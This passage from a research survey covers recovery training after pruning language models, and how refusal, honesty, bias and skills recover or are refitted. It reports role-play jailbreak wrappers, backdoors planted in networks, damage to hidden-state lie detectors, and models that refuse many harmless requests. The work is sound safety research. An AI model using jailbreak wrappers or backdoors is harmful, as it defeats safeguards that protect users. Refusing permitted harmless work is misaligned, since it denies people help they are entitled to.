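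The safety scores behind Dhoka and colleagues' retention figures combine two rates. If $u$ is the share of unsafe prompts that a model refuses and $o$ is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, the balanced score is

$$b = \frac{u + (1-o)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u-o}{2}$$

so it depends only on the gap between the two rates. A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does a model that refuses nothing.

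The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show how much this score can leave out. The unpruned model was overcautious, refusing half of the harmless prompts. Values marked "about" in the table below are calculated from the balanced score.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap in points | Retention of balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 46 | 1.00 |
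| Pruned | at most 51% | – | about 17 | 0.80 |
| 1M tokens, a sixth of them safety data | about 99% | 59% | about 40 | 0.96 |
| 4.48M tokens, a sixth of them safety data | about 98% | 52% | about 46 | 1.00 |
| 1M tokens, divided by damage | about 68% | 9% | about 59 | 1.09 |
| 1M tokens, no safety data | 50% | 6% | 44 | 0.99 |

The model trained without safety data has a retention of 0.99, which would normally count as full recovery. But it failed to refuse half of the unsafe prompts, while the original model failed to refuse only 3%. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, which raised the score by almost exactly as much as the unsafe prompts lowered it.

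The longer run with safety data came closest to restoring the original model's behaviour. It matched the original's refusal rates on both kinds of prompt, so it also restored its excessive caution. This is expected when the unpruned model writes the example answers. The two models could still refuse different prompts, even at the same rates.

Training without safety data widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 17 points to 44, nearly the original 46. The training apparently restored most of the model's ability to treat the two kinds of request differently, but not its original readiness to refuse.

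Dividing the data according to how much each score had fallen gave safety only a small share, because the balanced score had fallen less than most others. The resulting model had the largest gap of all. Many users would prefer it to the original, but it is not the model the developer tested and approved.

In SmolLM2, the balanced score showed more of the change. When the data was divided equally, the model refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones. With a mixture chosen to improve the overall average, it refused only 43% and 8%, and retention of the balanced score was 0.91 instead of 1.04. Dhoka and colleagues recommend always reporting both refusal rates.

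### Can recovery training weaken safety further?

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusal even in unpruned models. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes models whose refusal rates drop substantially after training on data from a single field. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that the damage is strongest in the middle and later layers. Recovery training is also fine-tuning, so it could damage refusal a second time.

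Qwen shows little sign of losing refusals when trained without safety data. It still refused 50% of unsafe prompts after such training, and none of the four pruned models refused more than 51%. One possible reason is that the unpruned model wrote the answers in the recovery data, so training made the pruned model respond more like the original. But this result comes from one small model and one mixture of data. Developers who train on answers from other writers, as is usual with specialist data, may see a different result.

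*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes a repair that needs no further training. The method finds a pattern in the original model's hidden state that accompanies refusal and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights. A similar transfer might work for pruned models, since the developer usually still has the original. However, pruning may have removed the layers that respond to this pattern.

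Honesty can decline in the same way. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model can still tell which questions it can't answer but often fails to say so. Resetting a few neurons to their earlier values and adjusting others to fit restored much of this honesty. As with pruning, fine-tuning had demoted the honest answer without erasing it. The garden-shop model that invented a price for the rake may have had the same problem.

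Pruning can also make dishonesty harder to detect. Some lie detectors read a model's hidden states instead of its text, and *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) finds that pruning can damage the signals they rely on. It proposes taking more account of these signals when deciding how much to prune from each layer. The experiments used no recovery training, so they don't show whether retraining would restore the signals.

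### Bias after distillation

The Minitron models had a great deal of recovery training after pruning. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested them on MMLU and on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In many BBQ questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | BBQ |
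|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 61.4% | 79.2% |
| Half the weights removed with Wanda, no training | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Minitron, half the layers removed, then distillation | 60.9% | 44.0% |
| Minitron, narrowed by half, then distillation | 58.0% | 43.2% |

BBQ questions have three answer options, so guessing would score 33%. After correcting for guessing, the Minitron model that lost layers kept 99% of the original model's score on MMLU but only 23% on BBQ. Although it was trained on about 94 billion tokens after pruning, it did worse on BBQ than the model pruned with Wanda, which had no training after pruning.

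Part of this difference probably comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The public Minitron checkpoints had not been instruction-tuned, while von Rad and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the other models wherever possible. Models may learn to say that a text doesn't contain the answer through instruction tuning. If so, the Minitron models lacked this behaviour because they never learned it from their recovery data, not because pruning removed it.

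BBQ scores can fall sharply without any change in training, though. Storing Llama's weights and internal values in 8 bits lowered its BBQ score to 56.8%, while MMLU fell only to 58.8%. Qwen-2.5-7B's BBQ score fell less, from 83.1% to 79.4%, after Wanda removed half its weights. The effect of compression on bias therefore varies a great deal between models.

Other studies of bias support this, although they didn't test recovery training. *Less Is More?* (2025) examined summaries of people's opinions and found that heavier pruning could make the summaries less fair while their quality held up. The pruning method mattered more than the calibration text. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse.

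### When pruning makes a model refuse more

Some pruned models refuse more harmful requests than the original models do. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to remove weights from the attention layers of three chat models, with no training afterwards. They tested the models on 2,250 jailbreak prompts, made by combining each of 225 harmful tasks with each of ten texts meant to get around refusal, such as instructions to play a character with no rules.

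Llama-2 Chat refused more of these prompts with 10 or 20% of its attention weights removed, with an average gain of 8.5% across five kinds of harm. With 30% removed, it refused fewer than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved with light pruning, but Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, didn't change. Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks, so gibberish doesn't explain the gains.

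They suggest that pruned models pay less attention to the wrapper, and they rule out a loss of understanding because scores on standard tests stayed nearly the same. But none of those tests measured instruction following, which Salim and colleagues found can decline early in pruning. A role-play jailbreak works only if the model follows its long and peculiar instructions, so light damage from pruning could make the wrapper less effective before it weakens refusal. Dhoka and colleagues used plain requests with no wrapper, and in their models refusal only fell.

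The amount of pruning also matters. Hasan and colleagues' gains had disappeared by the time pruning reached 30%, and in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* safety dropped sharply between 30% and 50%. Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers, which may do more damage than zeroing the same percentage of individual weights throughout the model.

A developer can also choose which weights to remove to make a model safer. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly each weight contributed to a model's unsafe and safe answers. They then removed about 3% of the weights in small steps, starting with parts of the network that mattered mostly for unsafe answers.

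| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Mistral-7B, the smallest model, became much more cautious after pruning but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its balanced score, the average of the share of harmful prompts without an unsafe answer and the share of harmless prompts without a refusal, was 77.3% before pruning and 76.4% after. The same score rose by about six points for Mistral-Nemo and about two for Mistral-Small, so the larger models did improve.

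Removing the 3% in one uniform pass reduced the quality of Mistral-7B's answers to 2.70 and still left 11.2% of them unsafe. The choice of weights to remove clearly matters. Hasan and colleagues had tested the same version of Mistral-7B and found that ordinary Wanda pruning did not improve its refusal.

Si and colleagues call the removed weights "unsafe tickets", after the lottery ticket hypothesis. The comparison is loose because they don't show that these weights could learn anything when trained alone.

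Orgad and colleagues removed a far smaller share of the weights, at most about one in 100,000. Jailbreaks then produced much less harmful content, while most general scores fell little, if at all. The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Harmful answers stayed rare even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing, so more frequent refusal doesn't fully explain the drop. Models with thorough safety training showed the clearest separation between the weights for harmful answers and those for other abilities.

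### Putting refusal back or protecting it

If pruning has removed a few weights that refusal needs, the simplest repair is to put them back. Li and colleagues tried this with six vision-language models after removing half of each model's weights with Wanda. They first looked for the attention heads with the greatest influence on how the model responds to harmful instructions. Within those heads, they restored pruned weights that mattered for safe replies and at least somewhat for ordinary ones. They did no retraining. The table shows how often harmful prompts led to an unsafe answer, averaged over two tests:

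| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | After repair | Lost safety regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.8% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |

The gains are large for a repair that restored at most about two in every 10,000 pruned weights, and they support the view that safety depends partly on a small number of weights. But most models regained well under half of what they had lost, and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, which recovered fully, had lost only three points. The rest of the damage may be spread over many weights, or the method may have missed some of the important ones.

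Li and colleagues also pruned Qwen2.5-VL in three ways. The models pruned with Wanda and an older method called SNIP scored almost the same on ordinary tasks (88.6 and 88.7, respectively), but their rates of unsafe answers were 14.5% and 6.4%. SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes, gave a slightly lower task score of 87.3 but an unsafe rate of only 3.1%, so selecting the model with the highest task score would have ruled out the safest of the three.

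Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, protect refusal during pruning rather than afterwards. Their method, like some others, keeps the full model in memory and chooses which channels to skip for each batch of prompts. It first runs a small part of the input through a few layers. If the resulting activations resemble those of known harmful prompts, it keeps the channels that such prompts use most.

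With 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of adversarial prompts under this method, 38% under the ordinary version and 32% when the skipped channels were random. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for how often the ordinary version made the same decision as the unpruned model, 57.5% in the text and 62.4% in a table. The protected version matched the unpruned model more often than either figure, at 74.1%. Patel and colleagues also found less toxic language at high levels of pruning, but they warn that this may only mean the text had become flatter and less coherent.

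Training can also make refusal less dependent on a few neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained a model to prefer safe answers while gradually switching off the neurons that mattered most for refusal, until the model had to refuse without any of those neurons. It then resisted a wide range of attacks better than before, gave more truthful answers and kept most of its general abilities. They worked in stages because switching off all the neurons at once makes safe behaviour harder to re-establish. Zhao and colleagues' gradual pruning had a similar advantage in mathematics.

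*Mask2Shield* (2026) uses a related method and pairs each harmful training example with a harmless one that the model must still answer. Without these pairs, the model could meet the training objective by refusing too often.

Both methods are designed to protect complete models from attack, so neither tests recovery after compression. But they show that other parts of a network can learn to refuse when its main refusal neurons are missing, provided the training data contain harmful requests. The trained model may be as safe as the original, or safer, but it is not strictly restored, because the training also changes how it responds to other prompts.

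### Removing unwanted behaviour

Some researchers have used pruning and retraining to remove rare behaviour on purpose. They targeted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger. In one face-recognition system, the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen.

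In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran ordinary inputs through three backdoored networks and removed the least active neurons. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary inputs had dropped by about four points. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, 77% to 13% for spoken digits and 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

An attacker can get around pruning by building the backdoor into neurons that ordinary inputs also use. The researchers therefore added training on clean data after pruning, and the combination worked better than either step alone. It removed some backdoors completely, but the traffic-sign backdoor still worked 29% of the time.

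Developers compress a model with nearly the same steps that are used to remove backdoors, which are pruning and then further training. These steps work against backdoors because backdoors are rare in the data and often localised in the network. Refusal can also be rare and localised, and nothing in the procedure separates wanted behaviour from unwanted, so compression could remove refusal too.

Removed behaviour can return quickly if the retraining task requires it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned small language models to find names in text. They ranked the neurons by how specifically they responded to place names and removed the top half. DistilBERT's F1 score, which reflects both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928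 after eight.

The neurons that took over had often responded to related concepts before, and many were in earlier layers than the ones they replaced. The score had almost returned, but the network was doing the task differently. The training data were full of names, so this experiment shows how fast a network can relearn a behaviour from examples, not whether the behaviour would return without them. Place names also weren't equally localised in every model. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing those that responded to place names.

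Training can also restore harmful behaviour. When Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models on harmful examples, the models regained most of their ability to write harmful answers, so pruning had left much of the underlying knowledge in place. But some of the retrained models copied the structure of a harmful answer without giving usable information, and a test that only counted refusals would have treated these replies as fully harmful.

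## How can restoration be told apart from refitting?

A pruned model's score might rise after recovery training for reasons other than restored abilities. A developer can check for the main ones with a few extra comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A skill left out of the recovery data entirely | The recovery data taught the skill afresh |
| The unpruned model, given the same recovery training | The gain comes from learning the test's style |
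| A same-shaped network, trained from scratch on the same tokens | The data and the shape are enough to reach the score |
| A rival with the same total training cost | The gain comes from extra training that nobody counted |

### Leaving a skill out

If a pruned model regains its ability to program from recovery data that contain no programs, the surviving weights must have held most of that ability. A failure to regain it is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues' pruned model recovered almost none of its programming ability when retrained without programming prompts, but a few programs might have been enough to bring it back.

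The original model must be good at the held-out skill, and pruning must have damaged that skill, or there is nothing to recover. The calibration text should also exclude the skill, because pruning tends to preserve skills that appear in that text.

Excluding a subject completely from a dataset is difficult. For *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) collected 1,920 chat examples from non-mathematical sources. A search for mathematical patterns still matched 200 of them, and 1 to 1.5% of the collection consisted of worked word problems. Test questions can also leak in. Sheikh screened a pool of mathematics problems for overlap with the tests and had to remove 91, including a 2026 competition problem that appeared word for word.

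### Training the unpruned model too

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by preparing it for the kind of question the benchmark contains, without using the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

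Researchers tested 56 models that had not been instruction-tuned. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics examples. After this fine-tuning, both gaps shrank to half a point.

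To check the method, they deliberately gave copies of older models an advantage by fine-tuning them on the task data. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When they gave both groups more of the same training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Recovery data often resemble the test in the same way, so the unpruned model should get the same recovery training. Let $U$ and $P$ be the scores of the unpruned and pruned models before that training, and $U^+$ and $P^+$ their scores after it. The share of the gap that recovery closed is

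$$1 - \frac{U^+ - P^+}{U - P}$$

Suppose pruning lowers a score from 60 to 30 and recovery training raises it back to 60. Ordinary retention, the recovered score as a share of the original, is then 100%. But if the same training lifts the unpruned model from 60 to 75, the gap between the two models has only shrunk from 30 points to 15. After recovery, a small Llama model pruned by Dhoka and colleagues wrote valid JSON twice as often as the original did. Training the original on the same JSON examples would show how much of that gain was unrelated to pruning.

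Salim and colleagues ran a related comparison by changing the order of the steps. Models they trained after pruning scored 0.9 points higher on average than models they trained before pruning. Recovery training had added no more than a point, so the same training seems to have been almost useless when done before pruning. That fits repair better than learning a style. But pruning may also have erased whatever style the earlier training had taught, and effects this small from single runs can't show which explanation is right.

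The untouched original should remain the standard, rather than the original after training, because training can also do harm. In one of Sheikh's experiments, 20 updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate cut an unpruned 35-billion-weight model's mathematics score from 96.0% to 48.1%. A pruned model could match the lower score without having recovered much.

Giving models equal training before a test also changes what the test measures. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe the resulting scores as a measure of a model's potential, which may differ from how well it works as released.

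The choice of data affects the result too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points. They propose reinforcement learning instead, first on a single labelled example and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. With this method, fine-tuned versions of a seven-billion-weight mathematics model lost nearly all of their 27-point average lead over the base model, although a version distilled from a stronger model kept an advantage.

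Wang and Heckel infer that the base model already had largely similar reasoning ability before the extra training. But the model may have gained some of that ability during the training, and equal scores after equal training are consistent with both explanations.

### Starting from random weights

Training a network of the same shape from scratch shows how much of a pruned network's score requires the weights it inherited. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained an eight-billion-weight Llama network on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights in eight different ways, and retrained each pruned network on 50 billion new tokens. They also trained networks of the same shapes from random weights, on either the 50 billion retraining tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests for five of the eight pruning methods.

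| How they removed half the weights | From scratch, 50B tokens | Pruned, then 50B | From scratch, 250B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, Minitron's rule | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Narrower layers, Minitron's rule | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Narrower layers, FLAP | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Individual weights, Wanda | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Two weights in every four, SparseGPT | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |

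When trained on the same 50 billion tokens, every pruned network beat its counterpart trained from scratch, so inherited weights help. Guessing would average about 34% on these tests. The network with fewer layers scored 30 points above that when pruned and 26 points above it when trained from scratch, so after that much training, most of a good score isn't evidence that anything survived from the original. The advantage of pruning also shrank as the researchers removed more weights, and it nearly vanished when they removed 81%.

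This comparison is less useful for short recovery runs. A network trained from scratch can't learn to write English from a million tokens, so a pruned model would easily outperform it even if pruning had badly damaged the model's skills. Better performance also doesn't show that the old behaviour has returned, because inherited weights can make a new solution faster to learn.

With 250 billion training tokens, the networks trained from scratch overtook both Minitron versions. Xu and colleagues conclude that only pruning individual weights passes on knowledge that more data can't replace. Their results only partly support this, since FLAP, which narrows whole layers, kept the largest lead of all eight variants, and the SparseGPT version in the table fell slightly behind.

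Matching the number of tokens also leaves the amount of computation unequal. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the smaller networks from scratch took almost 40% less computation than pretraining the large network, pruning it and retraining the result.

Comparisons between recovery methods also need to account for compute, since a method that trains longer may look better at restoring abilities for that reason alone. When Dhoka and colleagues counted the compute used in trial runs for their data plans, they included the training tokens but not the 21 rounds of testing.

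### How fast the ability returns

A suppressed ability should return faster than a lost one, so the speed of relearning can help tell them apart. Sheikh tested this on fine-tuned, unpruned models. The base model, with nine billion weights, solved 94.7% of 221 competition problems when made to reason before answering. Sheikh trained one copy on 579 worked solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both still solved about 95%.

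Both models then received 20 updates of unrelated training on everyday instructions. The model that had seen 4,480 solutions stayed at 94.7%, but the drilled model fell to 59.3%. Other drilled models fell further after training on puzzles that required a bare answer.

Sheikh next trained the damaged models on worked solutions to new problems, 32 per update. If $a_0$ is a damaged model's accuracy, $a_k$ its accuracy after $k$ updates and $a_{\text{ref}}$ that of the undamaged model, the share of the gap closed is

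$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}$$

Sheikh had decided in advance that closing three quarters of the gap in five updates would mean the ability was suppressed and not lost.

| Drilled on | Damaged by training on | Before | After 1 update | After 5 | $R_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions | Instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 93.9% | 0.98 |
| Its own solutions | Bare answers | 22.5% | 51.0% | 92.8% | 0.97 |
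| A stronger model's solutions | Instructions | 33.7% | 76.4% | 93.1% | 0.98 |
| A stronger model's solutions | Bare answers | 1.1% | 21.6% | 91.5% | 0.96 |

An earlier test without training had suggested instead that the ability was lost. Whenever a drilled model stopped too soon, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instructions and 6.5% after the bare answers, which was little enough to meet a criterion for lost ability that Sheikh had also set in advance. A test that relies on prompting alone can therefore make a suppressed ability look lost.

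Fast relearning could also mean that the skill is easy to learn, which may be why Lo and colleagues' model soon found names again. Sheikh's best answer to this objection is a second kind of training data, the base model's replies to chat prompts from non-mathematical sources, which show how to reason before answering but contain almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these replies closed 98% of the gap for the drilled model at 59.3% and 97% for the one at 22.5%. Such data could hardly have taught the models competition mathematics in 20 updates, so the ability must have been there already.

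Sheikh also measured how long it takes to learn a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model almost never succeeded, but after 140 updates on worked examples it solved 66.3% of the problems. This suggests that five updates is fast, though the comparison is rough because the two skills may differ in difficulty. The base model could also solve most of a small sample when given four times as many tokens, so training taught it a shorter method more than a wholly new skill.

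The five-update limit shouldn't carry over to pruning unchanged. Sheikh trained only adapters, so the base weights that could solve the problems stayed intact, while pruning deletes weights permanently. A pruned model might need hundreds of updates to compensate for the missing weights even if it still has most of a skill. A fairer test would compare how long the pruned model takes to relearn the damaged skill with how long it takes to learn a similar skill that the original model never had.

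### How many prompts rule out a rare failure

Suppose a recovered model gives no harmful answer to any of $n$ test prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that passes all 100 prompts could therefore still have a failure rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If the model fails one prompt, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. The most cautious of Dhoka and colleagues' original models refused 97 of 100 unsafe prompts, so its true failure rate could be as high as 7.6%.

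The prompts must be independent. Hasan and colleagues' 2,250 jailbreak prompts, for example, cover only 225 harmful tasks. If a model tends to respond to a task the same way regardless of the surrounding text, the test has closer to 225 independent prompts than 2,250, and the bound after a clean result is up to ten times as high.

The test inputs must also be the kind that matter, because the bound on the failure rate only applies to inputs like those in the sample. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 30,000 randomly chosen requests include about 30 harmful ones. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate on harmful requests could still be 10%. A developer who cares about refusal has to sample harmful requests directly, along with harmless ones that sound harmful. Such a sample still doesn't show how often the model fails against attackers, who keep searching for prompts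 that work.

Marking errors are another limitation. About 6% of the replies that Dhoka and colleagues' program counted as refusals were not refusals. If that program found no failures in 30,000 replies, it could still have missed hundreds, so people or a better program would have to recheck the replies.

For common abilities, the difficulty is showing that two scores are equal. A paper that finds no significant difference may simply have tested too few items. Dhoka and colleagues, who ran no equivalence tests, put the uncertainty from their 150 to 300 items per ability at about 0.1. A better approach is to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. When both models answer the same $n$ questions and a share $f$ of the items flip, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about

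$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With 10% flips, 200 questions give an interval of ±4.4 points and 1,000 give ±2.

The interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs. Four of the apparent gains in the weakest ability that Dhoka and colleagues reported passed a test that accounted only for the choice of questions, but only one passed when the test also accounted for differences between training runs.

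### A plan for one pruned model

Suppose a developer removes a quarter of the layers from a chat model with eight billion weights and has 50 million tokens of data for recovery training. The data contain mathematics and everyday instructions, but no programming and no questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as the one about an order with no price for the rake.

Before training starts, the developer writes down a margin of 3 points and the results that would count as restoration. The developer then does three separate training runs from the pruned model and three from the unpruned one, all on the same data, and also trains a network of the same shape from scratch on the 50 million tokens. If the developer wants to claim that this recovery method beats another, both methods get the same total budget, including any trial runs.

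Each model then answers 1,000 mathematics problems like those in the recovery data, 1,000 with new wording, 1,000 programming problems and 3,000 questions with missing information. Sampling several answers per problem shows whether a model can still produce a correct answer but has become less likely to. If programming scores stay low, the developer trains the recovered model briefly on ordinary programs and, separately, on programs in a made-up language that the original never saw. If the model learns the ordinary programs much faster, it still had part of the skill.

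The last three columns of the table show three possible outcomes for the recovered model. All figures except the number of updates are percentages.

| Test | Unpruned | Unpruned, same training | Pruned | Restoration | Refitting | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the recovery data | 80 | 84 | 35 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Flips from the original on those problems | – | 8 | 47 | 9 | 25 | 9 |
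| Mathematics in new wording | 79 | 80 | 34 | 79 | 50 | 79 |
| Programming | 60 | 60 | 10 | 58 | 12 | 25 |
| Updates to relearn programming | – | – | – | none needed | 400 | 20 |
| Notices missing information | 90 | 89 | 40 | 89 | 15 | 45 |

Learning the made-up language takes about 400 updates in every case. The network trained from scratch scores near zero on everything, which shows that the inherited weights matter but doesn't distinguish the three outcomes. The first row, the only one that many pruning papers would report, doesn't distinguish them either.

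In the restoration column, the recovered model stays within 3 points of both unpruned models on every accuracy test, including those of the skill and the behaviour that its data left out. It also has about as many flips as the unpruned model given the same training, so most of its remaining changes probably come from the training rather than the pruning.

Refitting gives the same mathematics score with almost three times as many flips, and the score drops by 33 points when the wording changes. The model takes as long to relearn programming as it does to learn a new language. It also detects missing information less often than it did right after pruning, so the recovery training weakened this ability.

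In the mixture, the model's mathematical ability has returned and carries over to new wording. Relearning programming takes a twentieth of the time needed to learn the made-up language, which suggests that the model still holds much of that skill. The habit of noticing missing information has hardly recovered. The developer could therefore claim restoration only for mathematics. The developer could next add programs and unanswerable questions to the recovery data, but would then need to hold out a skill other than programming.
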